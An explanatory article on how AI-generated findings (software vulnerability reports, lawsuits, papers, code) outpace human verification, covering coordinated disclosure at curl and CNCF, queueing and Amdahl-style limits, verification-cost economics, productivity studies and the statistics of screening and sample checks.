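# Verification, prioritisation and patching when AI produces more findings than people can check

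## How a finding becomes a fix, and where the work now piles up

A security flaw in a program's code can let an outsider read private data, crash a machine or take control of it. When a flaw is reported, someone has to verify that it is real, prioritise it by deciding how soon it needs attention, and patch, or fix, it by changing the code to remove it. Finding flaws used to be slow work for specialists, but language models now read source code and report suspected flaws by the thousand. The number of people who can check and repair them has not grown to match.

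Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is working with about 50 partners to search important software for flaws. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme dated 22 May, the company wrote that progress in security once depended on how fast people could find new vulnerabilities, but that now "it's limited by how quickly we can verify, disclose, and patch" the ones that AI finds.

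Anthropic sells the models that find the flaws, but people who receive the reports describe much the same situation. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which looks after Kubernetes and other widely used open-source programs, writes that non-experts can now find real vulnerabilities with minimal effort and can produce convincing but invalid reports just as easily. Both kinds of report go to maintainers, the people responsible for a piece of open-source software, who often do this work in their spare time. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need longer to write patches. By 2 November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

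A finding is anything that an AI system or a person reports as needing action, such as a suspected software flaw, a document that bears on a lawsuit, or a post that seems to break a platform's rules. Courts also face a flood of filings. *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (KQED, 2026) reports that Stanford researchers saw signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil suits, excluding debt collection cases, that people filed in two Californian counties in 2026. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that a judge of British Columbia's appeal court has warned litigants. Content moderators, who decide whether a flagged post stays up, have the same problem when software flags posts faster than they can read them.

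A finding is only a candidate until someone confirms it, and a candidate that turns out to be untrue is a false positive. Precision and recall measure how good a finder is. Precision is the share of reported findings that are true; vendors often call it the true-positive rate. Recall is the share of all real flaws that the finder caught. Suppose a program contains 40 real flaws and a scanner reports 50, of which 30 are real. Its precision is 30/50, or 60%, and its recall is 30/40, or 75%. Anyone with enough time can measure precision by checking the reports. Recall is harder to measure because it depends on how many flaws the program contains, which nobody knows for real software.

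### One flaw, from discovery to installation

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the standard roles in getting a flaw fixed: the finder, who discovers the flaw; the reporter, who tells the vendor; the vendor, who made or maintains the product; the deployer, who has to install the fix; and the coordinator, who helps the others work together. One person often fills several of these roles. For open-source software, the maintainers act as the vendor.

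The program curl moves data over networks and has billions of installations. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2025), describes the whole procedure for handling a flaw in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. He writes that curl's security team of seven experienced maintainers received three or four reports a week at the time and sent a first reply within an hour on average.

The finder today may be an AI model with a few lines of instructions. CNCF recommends asking an AI agent to list the source files most likely to contain vulnerabilities, then having it check them one by one. Little limits this stage except the cost of computing and the restrictions AI companies put on access to their strongest models. Somebody then has to narrow down the many candidates it produces. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft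 in which thousands of raw AI findings were reduced to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

Narrowing down the findings starts with reproducing each flaw. The usual evidence is a proof of concept, which is working code that triggers the flaw in the real program. CNCF has seen proofs of concept that do not compile, and others that attack code resembling the program instead of the program itself. Attacking similar code is easier for a model, and is a hint that the program may not be vulnerable in practice.

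A working demonstration does not prove that a bug is a vulnerability. If a program already requires full administrator rights, getting it to do something that only an administrator may do is not a vulnerability. Judging this requires someone who knows what the program is meant to guard against, and each report may take hours to days. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the same range for curl. In 2025, most reports described no real security problem, and the team closed them quickly. By October 2026, reports were arriving in large numbers, well written and technically correct, but often wrong about whether a bug endangered anybody. Stenberg finds that these better reports take longer to check, which makes sense because nobody can dismiss them at a glance.

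If the flaw is real, the curl team and the reporter agree on a severity rating of low, medium, high or critical, based on how much harm it could do. Of about eighty vulnerabilities the team confirmed over some five years, it rated only two above medium. This step can stall because the finder and the maintainer may disagree about the danger. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* defers to the maintainer in most such disputes.

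At curl, maintainers reproduce and rate flaws after receiving the reports. For some of Anthropic's findings, outside security firms reproduce and rate each flaw, and someone checks whether a fix already exists, before any maintainer is told. The order determines whether maintainers or these earlier reviewers spend time on false positives.

Either way, the report is sent privately. Under coordinated disclosure, the reporter keeps the flaw secret for a fixed period, traditionally 90 days, so that the maintainer can fix it before attackers read about it. Getting no reply is a common obstacle. Some vendors have no procedure for receiving reports, and sometimes one party stops replying. CERT/CC advises the other party to keep trying, and a coordinator can step in.

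The 90-day deadline is also getting shorter. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in other people's software, will publish after 60 days from February 2027 and after 30 from January 2028, according to Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. Both organisations reason similarly that if one model can find a flaw, another can too, possibly for an attacker, so keeping the flaw secret delays attackers less than it used to. Maintainers will have less time for each report while receiving more of them.

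The people who know the code have to fix it. CNCF's rule is that whoever owns a piece of code is responsible for fixing it, so a project cannot easily give the job to any programmer who is free. Stenberg says that once the curl team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. Anthropic reports that the high- and critical-severity flaws its model finds take two weeks to fix on average. Both can be true, because a quick fix may wait a long time for its author and then for testing.

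The flaw stays in everybody's copy of the program until the project releases a new version, which curl does every eight weeks. The curl team adds fixes for low and medium flaws to the public code early, without mentioning security. It holds back fixes for worse flaws until about 48 hours before the release, because anyone can read the public code and may work out what the change repairs. About a week before the release, it warns the groups that package curl for open-source operating systems. On release day it publishes an advisory and a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Each entry has its own number, which the CVE Program says lets different parties know they are discussing the same flaw.

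Fixes can go missing at this point. The researcher Roi Nisimi searched for "backport gaps", security fixes that a project has made in its main line of code but not in a released version. Attackers can search for these gaps too, and Bressers (2026) remarks in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* that such a search was once very hard and is now very easy.

Finally, whoever runs the program has to install the new version. Silvanovich calls the time between a fix's release and its installation the patch gap, and considers closing it as crucial as fixing flaws faster. Attackers can use language models to read a fix and build an attack from it almost immediately, so publishing a fix may temporarily increase the risk to people who are slow to update.

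### Backlogs and waiting times

A chain of stages delivers, over time, no more than its slowest stage can handle. Suppose that 50 reports a week reach a project whose maintainers can properly check 20. That 20 is the project's checking capacity. The backlog grows each week by arrivals minus capacity:

50 − 20 = 30 reports a week, or 30 × 52 = 1,560 after a year.

Clearing those 1,560 reports would take the team 78 weeks even if no more arrived. The backlog causes problems much sooner, though. If the team works in order of arrival, a report that arrives at the end of the ninth week has 270 others ahead of it, which is thirteen and a half weeks of checking, so its 90 days run out before anyone opens it.

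If the finder works twice as fast, 100 reports arrive each week instead of 50. The team still checks only 20, so the backlog grows by 80 a week instead of 30, and nobody fixes any more flaws than before.

This last step assumes that the new reports are no better than the old ones and that the team has no way of picking out the good ones. Write *A* for weekly arrivals, *C* for checking capacity, *p* for precision and *R* for the number of fixes that the maintainers can write in a week. In the long run,

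fixes per week = the smallest of *p* × *A*, *p* × *C* and *R*.

When *A* already exceeds *C*, raising *A* changes nothing, but raising *p* helps. If half of the 20 reports checked each week are real, 10 flaws go on to repair; if 80% are real, 16 do. A more accurate finder can therefore speed up repair when a faster one cannot, provided its reports take no longer to check. Stenberg's experience at curl suggests they may take longer. A finder can also raise *C* directly, for instance by attaching a proof of concept that runs against the program.

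Adding checkers helps only until they confirm flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. Suppose half of all reports are real and maintainers can write 15 fixes a week. Doubling checking capacity from 20 reports a week to 40 raises the number of confirmed flaws from 10 a week to 20. Fixes rise only from 10 to 15, so a backlog of confirmed flaws grows by five a week. Something similar is already happening. CNCF reports that many projects are stuck working out which reports matter most, while Kubernetes, which has more sophisticated procedures, has begun to get stuck developing and releasing fixes as well. CNCF expects the bottleneck to keep moving to later stages until it reaches the people who install the updates.

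Real backlogs seldom grow steadily for years, because someone eventually stops promising to clear them. The US National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and other details to CVE entries. In May 2026 it reclassified 29,000 backlogged entries as "Not Scheduled", according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. The label is accurate, but anyone who relied on the database's scores now has to rate those flaws some other way.

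Waiting times go wrong before arrivals ever exceed capacity. In the simplest model of a queue, with one checker, reports that arrive at random and checking times that vary a good deal,

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals),

where the time includes both the wait and the check itself. With a capacity of 20 reports a week and 15 arrivals, the average is 1/5 of a week, or one working day. With 19 arrivals it is 1/1, a whole week. About a quarter more reports have made everybody wait five times as long, although the checker can still, on average, keep up. At 20 arrivals the formula has no finite answer.

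Delays build up because reports arrive in bunches and checkers cannot save idle time for later. A checker with nothing to do on Monday morning cannot use that time for the six reports that arrive together on Thursday. If the checker has almost no slack, some of those reports will still be waiting when the next bunch arrives. Real teams have several checkers and will not match these exact numbers, but the steep rise in delays near full capacity is common to queues with irregular arrivals. In this model, a project has to leave a quarter of its checking time free to deal with reports within a working day on average, which is hard to arrange when the checkers are volunteers.

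## Why checking can cost more than producing

A team that receives 50 reports a week and can check only 20 would benefit if AI made reports cheaper to check, as it has made them cheaper to produce. There are economic reasons to expect that to be hard. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare the cost of having a machine do each task in an economy with the cost of having a person verify the result. They argue that as machines approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do most of the work people do, growth will depend on how much of the machines' output people can verify, because doing the work becomes so cheap.

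### Two costs and four zones

In their model, the cost of automating a task is

*c_A* = *H* / (*K_C* × (*A* + *K_IP*)).

*H* is the task's complexity, roughly how many things someone would have to measure to do it well. *K_C* is available computing power. *A* is public knowledge, such as published research (in the previous section, it meant arrivals). *K_IP* is private knowledge, such as a company's own records. Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating each task, and more knowledge of either kind also lowers it.

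The cost of verifying the result is

*c_H* = *w*(*S*) × *t_fb* / *S*.

*S* is the checker's experience, and *w*(*S*) is the price of that person's time, which rises with experience. *t_fb* is the feedback delay, the time before anyone can tell whether the work was right. It may be milliseconds for code that fails to compile and years for an investment in a young company. The formula divides by *S* because an experienced checker can often foresee how something will turn out without waiting for it. Computing power lowers the cost of automating but does not appear in the formula for verifying. Most of the paper's conclusions follow from that difference.

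A firm automates a task when *c_A* is less than *w*, the cost of having a person do it. It can afford to verify the result when *c_H* is less than the verification budget *B*, the most anyone will pay to check that task. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

As an invented example, suppose each task would take a person one day, and a day of anybody's time costs $400. Let *K_C* be 10, *A* be 8 and *K_IP* be 2, so *c_A* is *H*/100. Let the checkers' experience be 10, so verifying costs $40 for each day of feedback delay. The budget for checking is $200 a task.

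| Invented task | *H* | Cost to automate | Feedback delay | Cost to verify | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the date format throughout a program that has good tests | 1,000 | $10 | 0.05 days | $2 | Safe Industrial |
| Rewrite a backup system whose faults appear only when someone needs a backup | 5,000 | $50 | 100 days | $4,000 | Runaway Risk |
| Find out why a one-of-a-kind antique machine won't start | 100,000 | $1,000 | 0.5 days | $20 | Human Artisan |
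| Choose a laboratory's research programme | 300,000 | $3,000 | 1,000 days | $40,000 | Pure Tacit |

The firm can safely give the date format to a machine. It leaves the antique machine to a mechanic, since anyone can see whether the mechanic succeeded. It leaves the research programme to people, though nobody can afford to verify their choice either. The backup system is the troublesome case because using AI saves the firm $350, nobody will pay $4,000 to check the result, and competitors may already be skipping the check. Catalini and colleagues compare such output to a Trojan horse because it looks like good work until it fails.

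The verifiable share, *s_v*, is the share of tasks that are both cheap to automate and affordable to verify, which is one in four here. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify. Both shares are two in four here, so the gap is zero, although the backup system is plainly a problem. The authors acknowledge that the gap can be negative when people can check many things that machines cannot yet do. A better measure of danger is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, which is one in four.

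If computing power grows tenfold, the costs of automating fall to $1, $5, $100 and $300, all below $400, while the costs of verifying stay the same. The antique machine moves into the safe zone and the research programme into the risky one. The verifiable share doubles to a half, so the firm gets a larger amount of dependable work from machines. The gap, which is the share of tasks that the firm can automate but not afford to verify, also doubles to a half. Further growth in computing power changes neither share, because the firm can already automate every task and people can afford to check only half of them.

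More experienced checkers would hardly help with the backup system. At the same pay, they would need over twenty times the experience to bring the cost from $4,000 to under $200. But the cost also depends heavily on whether anyone can think of a quick test. If someone restored a test backup the same afternoon, the delay would fall to half a day and the cost to $20.

### What makes a check expensive

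In this model, delay costs money even while nobody is working. Catalini and colleagues count the whole time an error could stay hidden, because whoever approved the work has to answer for it throughout that time. Reading an investment proposal may take an hour, but whoever approves it is responsible for the decision for years. Catalini and colleagues think people first took up AI for chat, images and short pieces of code because a user can judge these in seconds. Some very difficult work is also easy to check. For example, a mathematician can confirm a proof without knowing how a machine found it.

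Good checkers are scarce because people learn to check mostly by doing the work themselves, and hiring better checkers may not lower the bill. Suppose an expert with twice the experience needs half the time but charges three times as much an hour. Each check then costs one and a half times as much. Catalini and colleagues call this "verification cost disease", and it happens whenever pay rises faster with experience than speed does. Even someone who can easily judge the work of one AI agent has no time to do the same for a hundred.

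A checker often has to work out how somebody else reached a conclusion. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that a scientific paper's validity often takes more work to verify than its novelty or significance. A reviewer can get a first impression of whether a result is new or important from the abstract and a figure. To find out whether the claims hold, the reviewer has to trace each one to its evidence, recover unstated assumptions, and judge whether the methods suit the question.

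An author knows how a paper's claims depend on its evidence, assumptions and definitions, but writes the argument as prose without setting out these links, so every reader has to work them out again. If ten readers each take three hours to do this, they spend thirty hours on work the author could have done in five. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" beside the paper, a chart of these links, and has built a prototype. Authors would do the extra work and readers would get most of the benefit, so journals would probably have to require it.

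When an AI system wrote the paper, there may be no underlying argument to recover, and the person who requested the paper may not notice. In *The Socratic PAUSE*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) warn that researchers who work with AI can come to feel they understand more than they do.

Readers can also no longer take a plausible paper as a sign of quality. Writing one used to take expertise and months of work, which put off many people who had nothing to report. Ma argues that scientific publishing relied on this as a rough filter. Suppose a journal used to receive 100 sound papers and 10 careless ones, and each took three hours to check. Checking them all took 330 hours, or 3.3 hours per sound paper. If AI raises the number of careless papers to 300 and they look as good as the sound ones, checking them all takes 1,200 hours, or 12 hours per sound paper, even though each check still takes three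 hours. In the terms of the previous section, precision has fallen from 91% to 25%.

In October 2025, Ma writes, the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv started requiring survey articles to pass peer review before being posted, because AI had made them so easy to write. But AI has also affected peer review. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference.

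### The speed-up limit

However good AI becomes at producing, the work it leaves to people limits the overall gain. Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which writing takes six and everything else, including checking, takes four. If the writing becomes free, the job still takes four hours, and the team can finish 10/4, or 2.5, times as many jobs. In general, if AI makes a share *s* of the work free,

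greatest possible speed-up = 1 / (1 − *s*).

If AI cut writing time to zero, a job would go 2 times as fast if writing were half the work, 2.5 times as fast if it were 60% and 10 times as fast if it were 90%. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In the 60% case, most of the gain comes well before writing time reaches zero. If AI does the six hours of writing in a ten-hour job ten times as fast, the job takes 4.6 hours, a speed-up of 2.17 times. Further improvements in writing speed can raise that to at most 2.5 times.

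This assumes that AI's output needs no more checking than a person's. If *v* is the extra checking as a share of the original job, the limit becomes 1 / (1 − *s* + *v*). Two extra hours of checking in the ten-hour job reduce the speed-up from 2.5 to 10/6, or 1.67. Six extra hours cancel it, and more than six make the team slower than without AI.

*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) describes a trial by the research group METR in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. They expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down by 19%. Extra checking may not explain the whole delay, and the trial used tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than today's.

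A team can easily beat the limit by doing less of the remaining work. If it stops checking carefully, it can work more than 2.5 times as fast, at least until the mistakes it missed cause problems.

### What programmers and scientists have produced

Software is a good place to test this because programmers leave a record of each stage. They save changes as "commits", propose them to colleagues as "pull requests", and publish numbered versions of the program as "releases". In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, using public activity and Microsoft's records of who used AI tools. They matched each developer who took up a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

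The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. With all three, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, but the gains shrank to 3.9 times as many files, 2.8 times as many commits, 2.5 times as many pull requests, 1.5 times as many projects and only 1.3 times as many releases. By the speed-up limit, a team would get a gain of 1.3 times if AI did about 23% of its work instantly.

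Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks at the later stages, and they derive a ceiling of their own. Suppose that 1% more code raises the output of the next stage by *θ*%, while the people at that stage work exactly as much as before. Even with unlimited code, the output of that stage can then grow by a factor of at most

(1 − *θ*)^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)).

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human effort. If *σ* is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which makes the exponent −1/3. If *θ* were 0.6, the ceiling would be 0.4^(−1/3), or about 1.36 times. This is well below the speed-up limit of 2.5, partly because this calculation keeps everyone at their old stage, while the speed-up limit lets people who have finished writing help with the rest.

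A shortage of reviewers could explain the shrinking gains, but so could other things. Users discard some of the code before it reaches a reviewer. Bhati cites a Stanford collection of 6,000 coding sessions in which users kept only 44% of what the agents wrote. Developers may also have had no reason to publish more versions. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had generally risen across four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The study also relies mostly on public code, leaves out software that companies write for themselves, and can measure quality only indirectly.

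*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after taking up AI, using colleagues in the same month as a control, and found a gain of about 1.5 times. They cannot tell how much of the remaining increase was also due to AI.

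The firm's pull requests grew 3.1 times and its number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. People did more reviewing in total, but the firm kept up mainly by handing review over to AI systems. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Light human review seems common elsewhere too. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review.

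The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if the missing reviews would have caught many serious mistakes. Each developer undid about 1.4 times as many changes as before, but total output per developer grew faster, by a factor of about 1.8 on the same measure. This counts against the idea that barely checked code soon causes widespread failures.

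It is much weaker evidence about slow damage because, as He and colleagues point out, counting undone changes misses hidden defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The firm also had unlimited budgets for AI tools, and developers chose when to start using them, so other companies should probably expect smaller gains. The results are also hard to use as a test of Catalini and colleagues, who expect unverified work to look fine until the feedback delay has passed. The rate of undone changes would stay flat if they were right, but also if the firm had simply been reviewing too much before. Records of outages and security flaws over the next few years could distinguish between these explanations.

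Researchers have less to count in science, so they have mostly surveyed scientists. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found that scientists estimated AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey covered 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, and nearly half said their backlog was growing, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble's (2026) interview with Codreanu.

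The study, which was led by Google, a seller of AI, and relies on scientists' own estimates, concludes that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research. The growing backlog fits that conclusion, though more than half of the scientists did not report one. Some hypotheses may also be waiting for equipment, money or patients rather than for someone to check AI's work, and some scientists may be glad to have more ideas to choose from. However, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), a Campus Technology article on the same study, reports that researchers spend some of the time AI saves them on checking its work.

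In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) used OpenAI's records, rather than scientists' memories, to analyse over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request called for more scientific expertise. These follow-ups include requests for clarification or changes, and the count misses any checking that scientists did outside the chat. Still, the link with expertise fits the idea that the hardest work to check also takes the most expert attention.

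### Objections to the model

Catalini and colleagues assume much of what they conclude. In their analysis, computing power lowers the cost of producing but not the cost of checking, so the gap between the two widens. They also define verification narrowly, counting a check as production once a machine can run it, as with a software test. That leaves only the checks that still need a person, so we should expect verification to stay expensive.

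The model is not calibrated either. There is no agreed way to measure a task's complexity or a checker's experience, so nobody can use the formulas to calculate the size of the risky zone in a real industry. It also treats pay, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given, though in reality they would respond to events. A firm that would pay $200 to check its backup system might well pay $4,000 after an expensive failure. Finally, the model treats each task as either affordable to verify or not, but most firms can buy part of a check.

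Checking may come to take little effort. The backup example shows how much work a quick test can save, and AI might be good at inventing such tests. Firms can also have one AI system check another's work, though Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may miss the same errors. Early evidence does not show that AI reduces the work people do. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined projects that had adopted GitHub's AI reviewer and found that maintainers afterwards reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each.

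Ma doubts that better AI will be enough, partly because someone who submits a worthless paper saves the effort of writing it, while somebody else has to check it. Careless authors can also go on using poor tools long after good ones exist. Ma also argues that an improved generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers, each of which someone has to verify separately. This argument is weaker than the one about incentives, because a machine also has to generate each paper separately, and an efficient enough automatic checker could keep pace.

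The economists Agrawal and co-authors think judgment is the scarce resource. In their 2025 model, as Catalini and colleagues describe it, AI replaces the effort of carrying out an idea, which makes human judgment more valuable. Judgment here means seeing where an improvement is possible and knowing which action is best in the circumstances. Better tools may make full automation less likely, because machines need someone to specify these judgments in advance, while people can adapt as they go.

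Catalini and colleagues reply that AI agents will increasingly make such judgments themselves, and that people will still lack the time to verify all the agents' work. A company's most experienced staff should mostly choose what the machines work on if Agrawal and co-authors are right, and mostly check the results if Catalini and colleagues are right.

The studies of programmers do not settle whether releases lag behind code because nobody has time to review it or because developers have run out of ideas worth releasing. Use of new apps has stayed flat, which fits a shortage of good ideas at least as well as a shortage of review time. With software flaws, the two explanations are nearly the same. Deciding whether a real bug endangers anybody is the part of the check that takes a curl maintainer the most effort, and it is also a judgment about what the program is supposed to protect.

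## Choosing what to check, and what a partial check proves

A team that can check only 20 of its 50 weekly reports has to choose which 20 to check and decide how far to trust the other 30. Most teams choose with a quick screen, such as a skim or a score from another AI system. How well the screen works depends heavily on how many of the reports are real.

### Base rates

Suppose a scanner produces 10,000 candidates, of which 500 (5%) are real and 9,500 are false. A screen that catches 90% of the real ones and rejects 90% of the false ones passes 450 real candidates and 950 false ones. Its precision is 450/1,400, or 32%, so about two in three of the candidates that pass are false, even though the screen classifies 90% of each kind correctly.

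The general formula is

precision = (*r* × *p*) / (*r* × *p* + *a* × (1 − *p*)).

Here *r* is the screen's recall and *a* is its false-alarm rate, the share of false candidates that it lets through. The base rate *p* is the share of candidates that are real before any screening (in the first section, *p* meant precision). The same screen does very differently at different base rates:

| Base rate | Real candidates that pass | False candidates that pass | Precision |
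|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 995 | 4% |

A vendor could therefore test a product on a collection in which half the samples contain flaws, accurately advertise 90% precision, and sell it to a customer who gets 32%. The same problem arises in medicine, where the review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* warns against applying a test's precision among surgical patients to people at their first assessment, because doctors have already selected the surgical patients.

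When real candidates are rare, reducing false alarms raises precision much more than catching the last few real ones. If the screen in the example caught all 500 real candidates, precision would rise only from 32% to 34%. Cutting the share of false candidates it lets through from 10% to 1% would instead raise precision to 83%.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) tested AI flaw detectors on large, current programs and found that high shares of their reports were false. The researchers sampled up to 300 reports for each tool on each project, 6,442 in all, and had OpenAI's coding agent Codex judge them, so the results depend partly on Codex's judgment. In one project, 4,827 reports had the same cause. The tools flagged code for not checking for an empty result, but by the project's conventions the functions concerned never return one. A maintainer who knows that convention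 could dismiss all of these reports at once. Grouping similar reports before anyone checks them may therefore save more time than ranking them one by one.

### How far a screen can stretch a few checks

Suppose the team has time for 100 careful checks. It would find about 5 real findings if it picked at random from all 10,000 candidates, and about 32 if it picked at random from the 1,400 that passed the screen. Because the screen only passes or fails each candidate, producing more candidates would not raise that number. With 20,000 candidates, 2,800 would pass, and 100 checks would still find about 32.

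A screen that gives each candidate a score can do better, because the team can check the highest-scoring 100 and a larger pool may contain better ones. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, worked out a limit on how much this can help. Someone screens *K* candidates cheaply and verifies *B* of them carefully. The most they can learn is about

gain = *I_ver* × *B* × (*p* + *c* × √(*J* × *K* / *B*)),

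where *c* is at most √(ln 2 / 2), or about 0.59.

The gain is the reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *I_ver* is the number of bits a careful check yields when the candidate is worth checking, and *p* is the share of candidates worth checking. For flaw reports, we can take those to be the reports of real flaws. *J* measures the quality of the screen as the number of bits a candidate's score reveals about whether it is worth checking. The part in brackets acts as a hit rate, the share of careful checks that find something real. Without a screen, *J* is zero and the hit rate is *p*.

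Take a base rate of 1%, 10,000 candidates, 100 careful checks and a screen with a *J* of 0.001 bits. This is a very weak screen, since a perfect one would reveal about 0.08 bits per candidate. The calculation is

*J* × *K* / *B* = 0.001 × 10,000 / 100 = 0.1

0.01 + 0.59 × √0.1 = 0.01 + 0.19 = 0.20.

The upper limit on useful checks rises from 1 in 100 to about 20 in 100. The 0.19 grows with the square root of the number of candidates screened, so screening four times as many would double it.

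The ceiling is loose, though, and a team should not plan on getting near it. With these numbers, an intermediate step in You's proof gives a tighter limit of 6 or 7 useful checks in 100. If the scores also follow a bell curve, a screen this weak ranks a real candidate above a false one only about 60% of the time, and only two or three of the top 100 candidates would be real. That is still more than twice as many as random picking would find.

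How much a bigger pool helps depends on how the scores are distributed. Under a bell curve, extremely high scores are so rare that a much larger pool improves the top of the list only a little. Screening 100,000 candidates instead of 10,000 raises the average score of the top 100 from 2.7 to 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. Under a distribution with a heavy upper tail, a few candidates score far above the rest. With a Pareto distribution with exponent 4, for example, the same increase in pool size raises the average of the top 100 from 6.1 to 13.1 standard deviations above the mean. When the screen is weak, the number of extra real candidates found is proportional to this average.

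For software flaws, automatically running each report's proof of concept might produce scores with a heavy upper tail, since most would do nothing and a few would crash the real program. You suggests testing any screen by doubling the pool and seeing whether the best few candidates get noticeably better. If they don't, more screening is unlikely to be worth the extra computation.

You also proves that, if each score is the true probability that a candidate is worth checking, the best policy is to check the highest-scoring candidates. The expected number of useful checks is then the sum of their scores. A team can use this to test its screen. If the top 100 scores add up to 40 and the checks find 12 real flaws, the scores are probably too high.

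Simulations with 10,000 candidates and a base rate of 1% closely matched the theory for screens ranging from very weak to strong. But the simulated scores came from the model's own assumptions, so the match mainly confirms the mathematics. The model also assumes that nobody games the screen, although people who submit reports can learn what gets past it. And it assumes that every careful check takes the same effort, while a curl maintainer may spend hours on one report and days on another.

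How much a better ranking helps can also depend on how much a team is able to review. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026) studied databases of facts that language models had extracted from text. A second pass judged each fact, and the researchers used the results to decide which facts to review first. With a review budget of 10%, the new ranking made no significant difference. The old ranking was already almost perfect at the smallest budget, where 869 units of review found 867 errors among the facts extracted by the Qwen model. At a budget of 50%, the old ranking missed 612 errors that a perfect one would have found, and the new ranking missed 495. For facts from GPT-4.1, the number of missed errors fell from 316 to 136.

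These databases contained many wrong facts, so almost any sensible ranking could fill a small checking budget with them. When the researchers removed wrong facts until only a fifth of the remaining facts were wrong, the better ranking helped even at a budget of 10%, finding 22 more errors for Qwen and 56 more for GPT-4.1. Projects that receive mostly false reports are in a similar position, because real ones are scarce and easy to leave off a short list.

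### What a passed sample proves about the rest

People also check samples within a single document. Someone who receives an AI-written report with 80 factual claims may check five, find them all correct and accept the other 75. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculate how much trust in the report such a check justifies.

In their model, a good report contains no false claims and a bad one contains *f* false claims among its *n*. The checker picks *b* claims at random, and the report passes if all of them are true. A bad report therefore passes with probability

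*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*),

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*.

Suppose a report has 10 claims, two of them false, and the checker picks five at random. The first false claim goes unchecked with probability 5/10. If it does, four of the other nine claims are also unchecked, so the second false claim goes unchecked with probability 4/9. The check therefore misses both, and the report passes, with probability 5/10 × 4/9, or about 0.22. If the report has 80 claims, two of them false, and the checker still picks five, the probability is 75/80 × 74/79, or about 0.88.

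What the reader wants to know is how likely a report is to be good, given that it passed. Bańka and Chudziak call this the "predictive value of pass". If *g* is the chance that the report was good before anyone checked it,

predictive value of pass = *g* / (*g* + (1 − *g*) × *q*).

Suppose good and bad reports are equally common. Out of 100 good and 100 bad reports with 10 claims each, all the good reports and 22 of the bad ones pass, so the probability that a passing report is good is 100/122, or 82%. With 80 claims each, 88 bad reports pass, and the probability falls to 100/188, or 53%.

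| Claims in the report | Share checked | Bad reports that pass | All reports that pass | Chance that a passing report is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 22% | 61% | 82% |
| 20 | 25% | 55% | 78% | 64% |
| 40 | 12.5% | 76% | 88% | 57% |
| 80 | 6.25% | 88% | 94% | 53% |

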